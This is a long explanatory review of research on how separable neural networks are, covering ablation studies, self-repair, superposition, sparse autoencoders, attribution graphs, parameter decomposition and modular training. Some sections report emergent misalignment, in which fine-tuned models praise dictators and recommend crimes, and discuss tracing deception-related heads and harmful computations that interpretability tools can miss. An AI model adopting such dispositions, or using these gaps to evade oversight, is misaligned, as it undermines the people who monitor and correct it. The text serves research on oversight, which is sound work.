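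The total damage can be considerable even when the ratio is low, because the ratio uses the average loss across other abilities. If disabling a module lowers the score for its own function by 20 points and the scores for 30 other abilities by 2 points each, the ratio is 0.10, but the losses elsewhere add up to 60 points.

### Why the two studies may both be right

The two studies divided the work of a model in different ways. Exam questions about biology and history both require reading English, recalling facts and choosing an answer, so a network has little reason to process them separately. By contrast, predicting whether a stone will sink and guessing how a colleague feels require different inferences. One study's quantitative subject also combined mathematics with physics, which the other study placed in different domains.

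Armstrong and colleagues go further and propose that separate parts form only where the training texts use different words and symbols. Chinese and code differ in this way, while biology and physics questions do not. But Han and colleagues found physical and social reasoning tasks partly separate, even though both are in ordinary English. Either tasks that require different kinds of inference can also produce separation, or the larger models responded to differences in wording and format that the study's controls did not remove.

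The selection methods also differ. A neuron's activity shows what it responds to, while attribution estimates its effect on the answer, and Lange and colleagues found that the two criteria group neurons very differently. The number of neurons matters too. In Qwen2.5-32B, the coupling ratio rose from 0.08 for the top 0.05% of neurons to 0.11 for the top 0.1%, 0.21 for the top 1% and 0.39 for the top 5%. The subject study disabled 2%, so some of the entanglement it found may come from less specialised neurons. This can't be the whole explanation, because languages stayed separate at 2%.

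Model size could also explain the difference. The largest model in the subject study has 7 billion parameters, while the smallest in the other has 24 billion. The damage from disabling a language's own neurons increased with size across the three smaller models, but those models also differed in developer and training data. Applying both selection methods to the same tasks in small and large models from one family would help separate these explanations.

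### When other parts compensate

Disabling part of a network, called ablation, shows how the network behaves without that part, but may not show how much the part contributed before. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model as it recalled facts. Later layers often changed their output in response. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost support for the answer. The researchers still described the layers as "relatively loosely coupled", because each ablation affected only a few later layers.

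GPT-2's name-mover heads show how large the error can be. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's preference for the correct name over the other one measures 2.57. Removing the three main heads changes this by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing both groups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Gong and colleagues also prove that testing one component at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their method finds backups by measuring how much a component's importance grows after the main heads are removed.

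Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models of several families and sizes compensate for disabled parts, though the amount varied greatly between texts. The network divides the residual stream by its overall size before predicting the next word, so removing one contribution can increase the effect of the others. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this rescaling might account for 30% of the compensation.

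Their other explanation is that some neurons partly cancel what earlier components write. Suppose a head adds 1 to the score for a word and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3 even though no backup has switched on.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this account by removing a signal gradually. They studied how four models judge whether a statement is true, a decision in which one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect. If $\lambda$ is the strength of those neurons' signal, with 1 as normal and 0 as no signal, then a later component's contribution to the verdict approximately follows

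$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

With $\mathrm{own}_r = 0.2$ and $\gamma_r = -1$, the component contributes −0.8 normally and 0.2 once the signal is gone. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a reliable straight-line response, whereas a backup that switched on at a threshold would produce a bend in the line. Of those 68, 52 opposed the main signal. The size of the response also correlated with how closely the components' weights matched, so an analyst could partly predict it without ablating anything. In GPT-2's name-mover circuit, seven of the ten testable heads also had a straight-line response, and all seven opposed the main signal. Even so, Gong and colleagues' results show that backups can matter whatever the mechanism.

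Compensation can distort a coupling ratio in either direction. Suppose that without it, ablating a module would lower performance on its own function by 30 points and on other functions by 3, giving a ratio of 0.10. If other parts offset 70% of the loss to the module's own function, the ratio rises to 0.33, but if they offset 70% of the loss to other functions instead, it falls to 0.03. Compensation is also an interaction between parts, and ablating one part at a time can hide it.

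The effect of disabling neurons also depends on what replaces their activations. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing them with misleading activations, like the false signals a faulty module might send, lowered same-domain accuracy by about 18 points, averaged over the four domains. Replacing them with their average values, which represents a missing signal, lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. The coupling ratios were similar, at 0.11 and 0.13, which supports the finding that the domains are partly separate.

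Finally, disabling 0.1% of the neurons in the MLP blocks provides little evidence about the other 99.9%, or about the attention heads that carry information between positions in the text. The rising coupling ratio in Qwen2.5-32B suggests that the most important neurons are also the most specialised, so a study that tests only those will overestimate how separate the network's parts are.

### Emergent misalignment

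Besides ablation, researchers can disturb a network by *fine-tuning* it, which means training the finished model further on a small set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers unrelated to code, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. When Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The change therefore seems to have depended on what the examples implied about their author's intentions.

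In the springtail experiment, modules contained a local disturbance, but here the disturbance spread from code to unrelated subjects. Nadaf looked for how it spread in a model with 14 billion parameters. Nadaf ran the model on the same answers twice, first after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and then after one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations gave four directions in the 5,120-dimensional residual stream for each of four subject areas. The sets overlapped by 51% between areas, compared with 0.08% for random sets, and they existed before any harmful fine-tuning.

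Adding these directions to the original model's activations made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned. This result is the most comparable to an ablation, because the weights did not change. Removing the directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. But removing the misalignment directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, which may be why the misalignment did not spread. Editing the weights after fine-tuning did not remove the tendency to give misaligned answers. All of these results come from one model, and when Nadaf fine-tuned it on insecure code, the version presented as educational produced at least as many misaligned answers as the version without that framing.

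If this explanation is right, parts that look separate in a damage matrix can share a narrow link that affects how the model uses all of them. Evidence from a larger model also suggests this. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. An earlier version, Llama-3.1-70B, was one of the six models with partly separate domains and had a coupling ratio of 0.15. Separate abilities evidently don't guarantee that a harmful disposition will stay in one domain.

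Researchers still disagree about why the effect is so broad. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that the effect varies across questions. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the measured rate can change substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same answers, and a single rate doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. Fine-tuning also changes many weights at once, so the breadth of the effect doesn't directly measure coupling in the original network.

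### Abilities, goals and honesty

The ablation studies tested what models can do, but oversight depends more on what models tend to do. The social reasoning tasks include deciding whether an action is moral. A model could judge every action correctly and still act immorally. Separate neurons for language, arithmetic and social reasoning could also all serve the same hidden goal.

Honesty may be partly separate from other dispositions. When researchers pushed the fine-tuned Llama model's activations in a direction associated with honesty, its honesty score rose to 79.4%, well above the original model's, but 24.2% of its answers on the other test were still misaligned. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model that passes an honesty test has good aims in other respects.

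It is also unclear whether overseers should want dispositions to be modular. A harmful tendency confined to one domain would do less damage than one that spreads, but it would be harder to detect because tests in other domains would not reveal it. If a tendency spreads and the model gives misaligned answers to 6% of questions in unrelated domains, for example, 50 independent questions have about a 95% chance of producing at least one misaligned answer. A developer might therefore want abilities to be separate but honesty to be shared across domains, rather than wanting the whole network to be nearly decomposable.

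Researchers could investigate this by adding columns for honesty and harmful behaviour to a damage matrix, and rows for components involved in deception. *The Point of No Return* (2026) describes a way to choose such components. It uses attribution patching to estimate the effect of replacing each attention head's activations from deceptive reasoning with those from honest reasoning, then ranks the heads by that effect. Researchers could ablate the highest-ranked heads to see whether the model loses other abilities along with the deception, and search for backup components to check whether the deception is really gone.

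## Splitting a network's computation into features and components

Most of the ablation studies of language models disabled individual neurons, which may be the wrong parts to disable. Researchers have therefore looked for better parts, either directions in a network's activations or pieces of its weights. They have found many recognisable ones, and in at least some cases these are more separate from one another than neurons are. But each method leaves some of the computation unexplained, and an overseer can't assume that the unexplained computation is harmless.

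### Why neurons can look entangled

A *feature* is a direction in a network's activations that stands for something recognisable, such as "this text is in French" or "this text mentions a dog". Suppose a layer has two neurons, and each one carries one of these features. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees can make French raise both neurons equally, while a dog raises the first and lowers the second. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the two directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back recovers both features exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of rotation to show that neurons can respond to several features without the features themselves being mixed.

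The rotation changes the result of an ablation. Disabling either neuron halves the signal that later layers receive for each feature, so the coupling ratio is 1. Removing the French direction erases the French feature and leaves the dog feature intact, so the coupling ratio is 0. Saha and colleagues similarly found that ablating directions in a trained network separated two tasks, while ablating neurons did not.

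### Three features in two dimensions

Rotation can't explain every mixed neuron, because a layer has only as many perpendicular directions as it has neurons. *Superposition* is the storage of more features than that, in directions that overlap. With two neurons, a network can store three features at angles of 120 degrees:

$$w_A = (1, 0), \quad w_B = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad w_C = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

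If the features have strengths $a$, $b$ and $c$, the activations are $h = a\,w_A + b\,w_B + c\,w_C$. A later layer that reads feature A along its own direction gets

$$h \cdot w_A = a - \tfrac{1}{2}b - \tfrac{1}{2}c$$

The last two terms are *interference* from the other features. Neurons that output zero for negative inputs can remove some of it:

| Features present, each at strength 1 | Readings of A, B and C | After setting negative readings to zero |
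|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single feature perfectly, two features at half strength, and three not at all. This works well if features are rare. If each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only 0.03% of inputs. If each is present half the time, interference affects half of inputs.

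Features in superposition can be nearly, but not completely, separate. In this example, removing direction A from the activations also removes a quarter of B and a quarter of C, a coupling ratio of 0.25, because the fraction removed is the square of the overlap. Wide layers allow much smaller overlaps. In GPT-2's residual stream, random directions typically overlap by only about 0.036, so removing one removes about 0.1% of another. But a network may store many thousands of features, and small overlaps can add up.

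Superposition can also hide features from simple monitors. Shi and colleagues describe two features stored in one dimension, one as positive values and the other as negative. A linear probe (a weighted sum of activations) explains at most half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are. A readout that sets negative values to zero before reading each feature explains 99% if each is present in 1% of inputs. The network's later layers may therefore still be able to use a feature that a linear probe can't read well.

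### Sparse autoencoders

In toy examples, researchers choose the feature directions. In a trained network, they have to find them, usually with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a small additional network that takes the activations $x$ of one layer and tries to rebuild them from a few features at a time. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form:

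$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The list $f$ contains the strength of each candidate feature, and the nonlinear function $\sigma$ can set small strengths to zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the features' directions, and they far outnumber the neurons. Training reduces the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero.

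The share of variance explained, the usual measure of an autoencoder's success, can be very misleading. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained autoencoders on ten language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and allowed 64 active features at a time. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance in the activations. But a few activations in this model are so large that about 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction. The autoencoders left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. Across the models they measured, this figure ranged from 12% to 33%.

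Replacing a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction can also have a large effect on its behaviour. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) cites an earlier test in which researchers did this to one layer of GPT-4, using an autoencoder with 16 million features. The modified model predicted text only about as well as GPT-4 had after 10% of its training.

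The features also vary between training runs. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features that did the most damage when ablated had no close match in a second autoencoder trained on the same activations. Delisle and Tan traced this to the dominant direction. An autoencoder can rebuild that direction by combining several features that each point partly along it and whose other parts cancel. Removing one of these features breaks the cancellation and harms the model, even though nothing in the original network may correspond to that feature. An ablation can therefore detect an interaction that the autoencoder created.

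Delisle and Tan largely solved this problem by removing the dominant direction before training and restoring it afterwards. In the affected models, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features then recurred in other runs. But only 44% to 68% of all features did, so an overseer relying on these features would still get a somewhat different list of parts from each run.

### Attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer stores, but not how the network computed it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, map the steps between features for one prompt at a time:

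1. They train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a network whose features read the residual stream at one layer and help imitate the outputs of the MLP blocks at that layer and later ones.
2. They run the original model on a prompt and hold its attention patterns fixed. Wherever the transcoder's imitation is wrong, they add an *error node* to make up the difference.
3. They calculate the direct effect of each feature on each later one, $A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the earlier feature's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection.
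4. They remove features and connections that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%.

For example, given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", a model continues with "DAG". In the graph, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features for their first letters, which promote "DAG".

Ameisen and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using a transcoder with 30 million features. About 235 features were active for each piece of text, and the reconstruction error was 21.7%. In a smaller, 18-layer model, the error was 11.5%. They then replaced the smaller model's MLP blocks with its own transcoder, without error nodes to correct it, and tested it on prompts that the original model answered correctly but without great confidence. Its most likely next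 word matched the original's on only half of them. Anthropic has since released open-source tools for making such graphs.

The graphs don't show what causes the model's attention patterns, and those causes sometimes include the important step. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. In the graph, this choice traces back to a feature that responds to text following "(B)", which doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. It took further investigation to find three features that seem to mark the correct answer.

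The transcoder may also compute the right output differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing features and comparing the effects in the two models. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over more layers. The graphs are therefore useful for suggesting explanations, which researchers have to test on the original model.

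### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition splits the network's own weights instead of training a substitute for its layers. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes two early versions. Attribution-based parameter decomposition looks for components that add up to the original weights and keeps only those with the highest attribution for each batch of examples. Each component is as large as the whole network, so the method takes a lot of compute. Stochastic parameter decomposition uses smaller components and trains a separate network to predict which of them each input requires.

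Bushnaq and colleagues developed the stochastic version further and applied it to a complete language model. (Lucius Bushnaq was also on the AI Safety Camp team that looked for a measure of modularity in 2022.) They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple *subcomponents*:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c\,v_c^{\top}$$

Each subcomponent reads activations along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. For each piece of text, the separate network gives every subcomponent an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The researchers then multiply the subcomponent by

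$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

A subcomponent with importance 1 stays intact. If its importance is 0, the value of $r_c$ determines whether it disappears, shrinks or stays. The network's output should remain nearly the same for every combination of values. The 2025 method tried random combinations, while the 2026 method also searches for the combinations that change the output most. This search helps find subcomponents that cancel each other, because removing only one changes the output even though removing both may not.

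The decomposed model has four layers and 67 million parameters, less than 1/350 the size of the smallest model in which Han and colleagues found partly separate domains. It uses about 10,000 subcomponents, with an average of 205 for each piece of text. Keeping only the subcomponents with nonzero importance raises the prediction error from 2.71 to 2.94 nats, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training.

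When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, which suggests that the method finds parts that belong to the network. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all the features available to them, often by splitting broad features into narrower ones. The subcomponents also spanned multiple attention heads, so heads may be as poor a choice of parts as neurons.

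However, the supposedly unimportant subcomponents still matter in some combinations. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.83, on a scale where zero means identical. After 160 steps, they differed by 25, and the model no longer showed the original behaviour.

### Measuring interactions directly

These pieces help test near-decomposability only if researchers can measure how they interact. This is straightforward for attention scores. Before the final rescaling, each score is a sum of terms that each involve one subcomponent from the query matrix (what a head looks for) and one from the key matrix (what it matches against). These pairwise terms account for the whole score, apart from a small part of the weights that the decomposition leaves out. The second layer of the 67-million-parameter model has 15 query subcomponents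 and 48 key subcomponents, which makes 720 possible pairs. Removing one pair's contribution eliminated attention to recent words in every head that had attended strongly to them.

MLP neurons are harder to analyse because their nonlinear functions can combine many signals at once. Bushnaq and colleagues estimated how strongly each subcomponent changes another's effect on these neurons, compared with its effect on itself. Most interactions were weak. Many of the strong ones occurred within groups of subcomponents that tend to be active together, like the blocks in Simon's matrix. Others came from a few subcomponents that interacted with almost everything, as household consumption does in Simon's account of the economy. One layer had many more interactions than the rest, perhaps because the decomposition worked poorly there. The researchers call this analysis preliminary, and it doesn't show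 how much the interactions affect the model's output.

To measure that, researchers can switch inputs or components on and off and break the output into the effects of single items, pairs, triples and so on. Sparse interaction methods save work by assuming that only a few of these terms matter. If single items and pairs explain most of the output, the system is much easier to describe. But a high percentage can still hide a serious exception. Suppose ten inputs are each +1 or −1 at random, and a network's score is

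$$y = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{10} - 20\,T$$

where $T$ is 1 if all ten inputs are +1 and 0 otherwise. Single and pairwise effects explain 96% of the variance in $y$. But when all ten inputs are +1, which happens once in 1,024 cases, the true score is −10 and the best description with only those effects predicts about +9. If a positive score means "approve", the description gets this case exactly wrong.

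### Does understanding the pieces explain the whole?

Even a complete list of a network's pieces and connections might not be enough to understand it. An engineer could know how a processor's logic gates combine to run a program that trains a neural network and still have no idea what the network has learned. Some alignment researchers conclude that interpretability does not *compose*, meaning that understanding the pieces and their connections need not produce an understanding of the whole. If so, the hardest problem could remain unsolved even if thousands of researchers each explained a small circuit.

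The reply is again that logic gates are the wrong pieces. The same engineer can understand an ordinary program through its functions, because each does a limited job and passes only a few values to the others. For a neural network, better pieces might restore composition in the same way. Bushnaq and colleagues turn this reply into something researchers can test. Suppose the components in a set $S_1$ reproduce the network's output on one input, and those in $S_2$ reproduce it on another. If the explanations compose, the components in both sets together should reproduce both outputs:

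$$f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1), \qquad f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_2 \mid S_2)$$

This rules out some worthless explanations. For instance, an analyst could build a separate component to give the right answer for each training example. Each would work perfectly alone, but the collection would be a lookup table that explained nothing about the network. The collection fails because adding the components for other examples would generally spoil each answer.

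The 2026 decomposition has so far passed this kind of test only partly. In one example, the model had to close an angle bracket after "< u , v". With everything else removed, 14 subcomponents were enough to predict the bracket, but the prediction failed when a search could restore harmful combinations of the removed subcomponents. For a slightly shorter version of the prompt, an explanation chosen to withstand such a search needed 162 subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is necessary, and requiring complete robustness could rule out explanations that are good enough in practice.

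Passing the test would show only that the pieces work together, and people would still have to understand the result. The 205 subcomponents active for a typical piece of text form 20,910 possible pairs. If nearly all of those interactions are negligible, a person or an automated tool might be able to follow the rest. Near-decomposability would then help people combine explanations of the parts into an explanation of the whole, provided the remaining connections are also simple enough to interpret.

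### What may be in the remainder

A small average remainder may be acceptable in a scientific description of a network, but an overseer also has to consider whether a rare but important computation is hidden in it. Suppose a harmful computation is active on one piece of text in 10,000 and accounts for half of the variance in the activations there. If total variance is similar across texts, the computation accounts for only 0.005% of the overall variance. Even the lowest remainder that Delisle and Tan found, about 12% outside the dominant direction, could contain about 2,400 such computations.

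Sparse autoencoders are most likely to miss rare features, because training reduces the average error. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data with 3,200 known feature directions, some much more common than others. Two types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most common.

The size of a remainder also does not show how much it affects behaviour. In an experiment that Shi and colleagues review, researchers divided a model's representation of a concept into two parts, the smaller of which typically had 6% to 7% of the variance. Replacing the smaller part with the corresponding part of another concept put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the larger part. The experiment used proprietary models and other researchers have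 not yet replicated it, but it shows why an overseer should not dismiss a component because it is small.

Sometimes the remainder covers the text that an overseer needs to understand. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software, disguised with irregular spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace how it had recognised the request. If the model had complied, the graph probably wouldn't have shown why either.

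An overseer can use the unexplained remainder without understanding it. A large error on an input is a sign that the explanation doesn't apply there, so the overseer could send that case for closer inspection. Researchers can also remove the remainder and see whether the model's behaviour changes. But checking the size of the error can miss an important computation if its contribution is small, and removing the remainder reveals that computation only on an input that activates it. Compact proofs don't need such an input because they assume the worst about whatever is unexplained, which is one reason their guarantees are so weak.

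## Experiments that make networks more or less separable

Researchers can train a network to be easier to separate into parts, rather than look for better ways to take apart a finished one. Such experiments can also show whether separability has any effects, which measurements of ordinary networks can't. Some methods make circuits much smaller or let developers delete chosen knowledge, while others produce modules that are no more specialised than before. The methods require anywhere from about 5% more computation to a thousand times as much, and the largest networks in these experiments have about a billion parameters.

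### Evolving modules

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon used simulated evolution to design logic circuits. Their program repeatedly generated candidate circuits, kept those that best computed a target function, and altered them at random. With a fixed target, the resulting circuits were highly tangled. Kashtan and Alon then changed the target every 20 generations but kept most of its subproblems. For example, a target might alternate between "exactly one of A and B is on, and exactly one of C and D is on" and the same statement with "or" in the middle. Under these *modularly varying goals*, the circuits had higher Q scores, and their modules matched the shared subproblems. They also reached a given level of performance in fewer generations than with a fixed target.

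A likely reason is that a circuit with a separate part for each subproblem needs only a small change when the target switches. But the AI Safety Camp team tried to reproduce the result in 2022 and tentatively concluded that it did not replicate, although the original paper's outdated conventions made the experiment hard to repeat exactly.

In 2013, Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson tested a different selection pressure, a cost on connections. Their simulated networks received eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right, and had to detect whether both sides contained a certain type of object. They selected some populations for performance alone and others for both performance and low connection costs. After 25,000 generations with an unchanging target, the populations with connection costs were significantly more modular. They also performed better as a group,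 but the single best networks came from selection for performance alone. Adding modularly varying goals to connection costs further increased both modularity and performance.

Neither pressure clearly explains why modules are so common in nature. Pressure to limit connections could explain modules in the brain, because long nerve fibres take material and energy and slow down signals. It explains them less well in bacteria, whose signalling is also modular but doesn't obviously depend on connections that use many resources. Modularly varying goals could explain why animals have separate systems for digestion and movement, because food and terrain vary somewhat independently. But many environments don't change in such an orderly way, and some hardly change at all. Simulations of gene networks suggest that modules may also form when a cell needs several stable patterns of gene activity that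 share many genes.

### Whether modules deserve the credit

Altenberg (2005), in *Modularity in Evolution*, argues that the evolutionary benefits credited to modularity come from alignment between the changes that mutations can produce and the changes that selection favours, not from modularity itself. Modularity may make this alignment easier, but it isn't sufficient.

Suppose one kind of animal has mutations that lengthen either its front legs or its hind legs, and another has mutations that change both pairs together. The first will adapt more easily if only longer front legs are useful, and the second if all four legs need to grow in proportion. When lengthening either pair is equally beneficial, a linked mutation gains about 1.4 times ($\sqrt{2}$) as much as a separate mutation of the same total size.

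Modules in a trained network are useful for oversight only if their boundaries match the faults an overseer wants to find or the abilities a developer wants to change. Separate modules for English and Spanish, for example, do not help a developer who wants to remove knowledge of viruses in both languages.

### Pressures in ordinary training

Gradient descent has at best weak versions of the pressures in the evolution experiments. Training data fall into natural groups, such as languages and subjects, but according to Sun and Guyon's *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023), each small batch of examples is usually drawn uniformly at random from the whole dataset. If 4% of the texts are computer code, a batch of 1,000 contains about 40 of them and almost never contains none. The network therefore learns all its tasks at once, whereas Kashtan and Alon's circuits had to keep adapting to new targets.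 Fine-tuning changes the goal, but usually only a few times.

Developers often penalise large weights, which might seem to resemble a connection cost. The effect depends on the form of the penalty. In this comparison, a network can send the same signal through one connection or split it between two:

| Penalty on a weight $w$ | One connection of strength 1 | Two connections of strength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
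| Weight decay, $w^2$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| L1 penalty, $\lvert w\rvert$ | 1 | 1 |
| Logarithmic penalty, $\ln(1+\lvert w\rvert)$ | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Weight decay, the most common of these, favours spreading a signal over many weak connections. It puts almost no pressure on weights that are already small, so it does little to remove weak links between groups. Consistent with this, Lange and colleagues found that penalties on the weights increased modularity only modestly.

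Pruning, which removes small weights, does not necessarily produce modules. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reports that pruning made networks trained on random data more clusterable, but no more clusterable than random networks with the same distribution of weights. Training for 1,000 passes through the data without pruning had no effect on clusterability.

Finally, ordinary training does not penalize connections for their length. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) point out in *Seeing is Believing* that swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes neither the error nor the usual penalties. Nothing in the training objective therefore favors keeping related neurons together. Liu and colleagues conjecture that this is why artificial networks are less modular than brains.

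### Penalising links between groups

Researchers can add the pressure towards separability that ordinary training lacks. Filan and colleagues tried adding a penalty that favours clusterable weights, and also tried starting training from clusterable weights. Both methods made basic networks more clusterable with little loss of accuracy.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, tested whether such networks are also easier to interpret. They assigned neurons to groups in advance and measured how much of a weight matrix lies within the groups:

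$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same group}}W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}$$

A $C$ of 1 means that no weights cross between groups. When they searched for two groups in an ordinary image classifier, $C$ was only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for random groups. They then trained networks both to reduce their usual error and to increase $C$, generally using four groups. In a small transformer that learned modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face), $C$ reached 1 in every component and the network still solved the task.

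The penalty also made circuits smaller. For each category of photograph, the researchers removed connections that did not contribute to the answer and counted the remaining parameters. Circuits in the ordinary classifier had an average of 61% more parameters than those in the modular one. Only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters linked different groups, so the penalty must have changed how the rest of the network worked.

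But the modules did not become more specialised. In the photograph classifier, individual groups were necessary or sufficient for certain categories, such as trucks, but this was also true of groups in the ordinary network. In Gemma-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, almost no groups specialised in a type of chemistry problem, with or without the penalty. The modules in GPT-2 were structurally separate, but the model still usually needed more than one per layer to produce an answer. When the researchers left only one module running in a layer, the modular version failed on 80% of samples, more than the ordinary version did.

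One possible reason is that the researchers chose the groups arbitrarily. They found that starting from groups already present in the network gave no lasting advantage, and suggest that the modules may have been the wrong size. Another possible reason, based on Altenberg's objection, is that nothing in the penalty makes the boundaries match differences between the tasks.

Golechha and colleagues conclude that modularity did not reduce overall performance, but their modular version of Gemma-1B did worse than the ordinary one. They also give a theoretical reason to expect modularity to limit a network. The number of nearly perpendicular features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, so dividing the layer greatly reduces that number. If a whole layer could store about 160,000 such features, four isolated quarters would store only about 80 between them. This would reduce both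 the number of features a researcher has to search through and the number the network can use.

### Making distance costly

Another approach gives every neuron a position and penalises long connections, so that groups of neurons can form where they suit the task. Liu and colleagues call their version *brain-inspired modular training*. According to *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), it combines an L1 penalty with a penalty for distance and a procedure that swaps neurons' positions. On simple tasks, such as calculating the value of a formula, the resulting networks had visible modules that reflected the task's structure.

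Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, applied the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. The agents moved around small grids, either to reach one of two keys or to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. One of the obstacle tasks was three-dimensional. Each agent's network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The penalty on a connection between neurons $i$ and $j$ was

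$$\lambda\,\ln\!\left(1+(d_{ij}-d_s)\,|w_{ij}|\right)$$

where $w_{ij}$ is its weight, $d_{ij}$ is its length, $d_s$ adjusts how much length matters and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The training program periodically moved the most strongly connected neurons to cheaper positions.

As the penalty increased, the networks developed modules that each controlled movement along one axis. In the obstacle tasks, the modules eventually became completely independent. In the key task, they still shared one input, the identity of the correct key, because both needed it. A penalty can therefore remove unnecessary links, but a task may require some links.

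The researchers tested the modules by changing their weights. In a strongly penalised network for the key task, disabling one module reduced up and down movements by 95%. In a less penalised network, disabling one module reduced movements along its axis by 91%, but disabling the other reduced them by only 42%. In the obstacle tasks, agents with a disabled module succeeded less often, but the share of their actions that ended in failure did not rise, so the remaining modules still produced sound decisions.

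A module that sent false signals did much more harm than a disabled one. In the three-dimensional task, reversing the signs of a module's weights lowered the agent's success by an average of 73%, compared with 36% when the module was disabled. In the key task, successful up and down movements normally outnumbered failures by 37 to 1. Disabling the module lowered this ratio to 9 to 1, and reversing its signs lowered it to 1 to 103. Independent modules therefore do not protect an agent from a faulty module that still controls some of its actions.

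By the time modules emerged, the agents' average success had fallen by 0.8% in the key task and by 11.4% and 12.5% in the obstacle tasks. Training also took 17% longer. But the final networks had at least about 90% fewer parameters, so they would take less compute to run.

The same penalty helped reveal a flaw in an agent trained to play Pong. Its sparse network was strongly connected to the opponent's position, because the opponent always followed the ball. An agent that relied on this could fail against a different opponent. Soligo and colleagues therefore removed the opponent's position from the input and retrained the agent, with only a small loss in performance. An overseer would want to find this kind of fault before deployment. But the Pong network had only one module, so the benefit came from having few connections. Other researchers had also already found the flaw by another method.

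### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI studied how having few connections affects language models. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The sparsest models retained only about one weight in 1,000.

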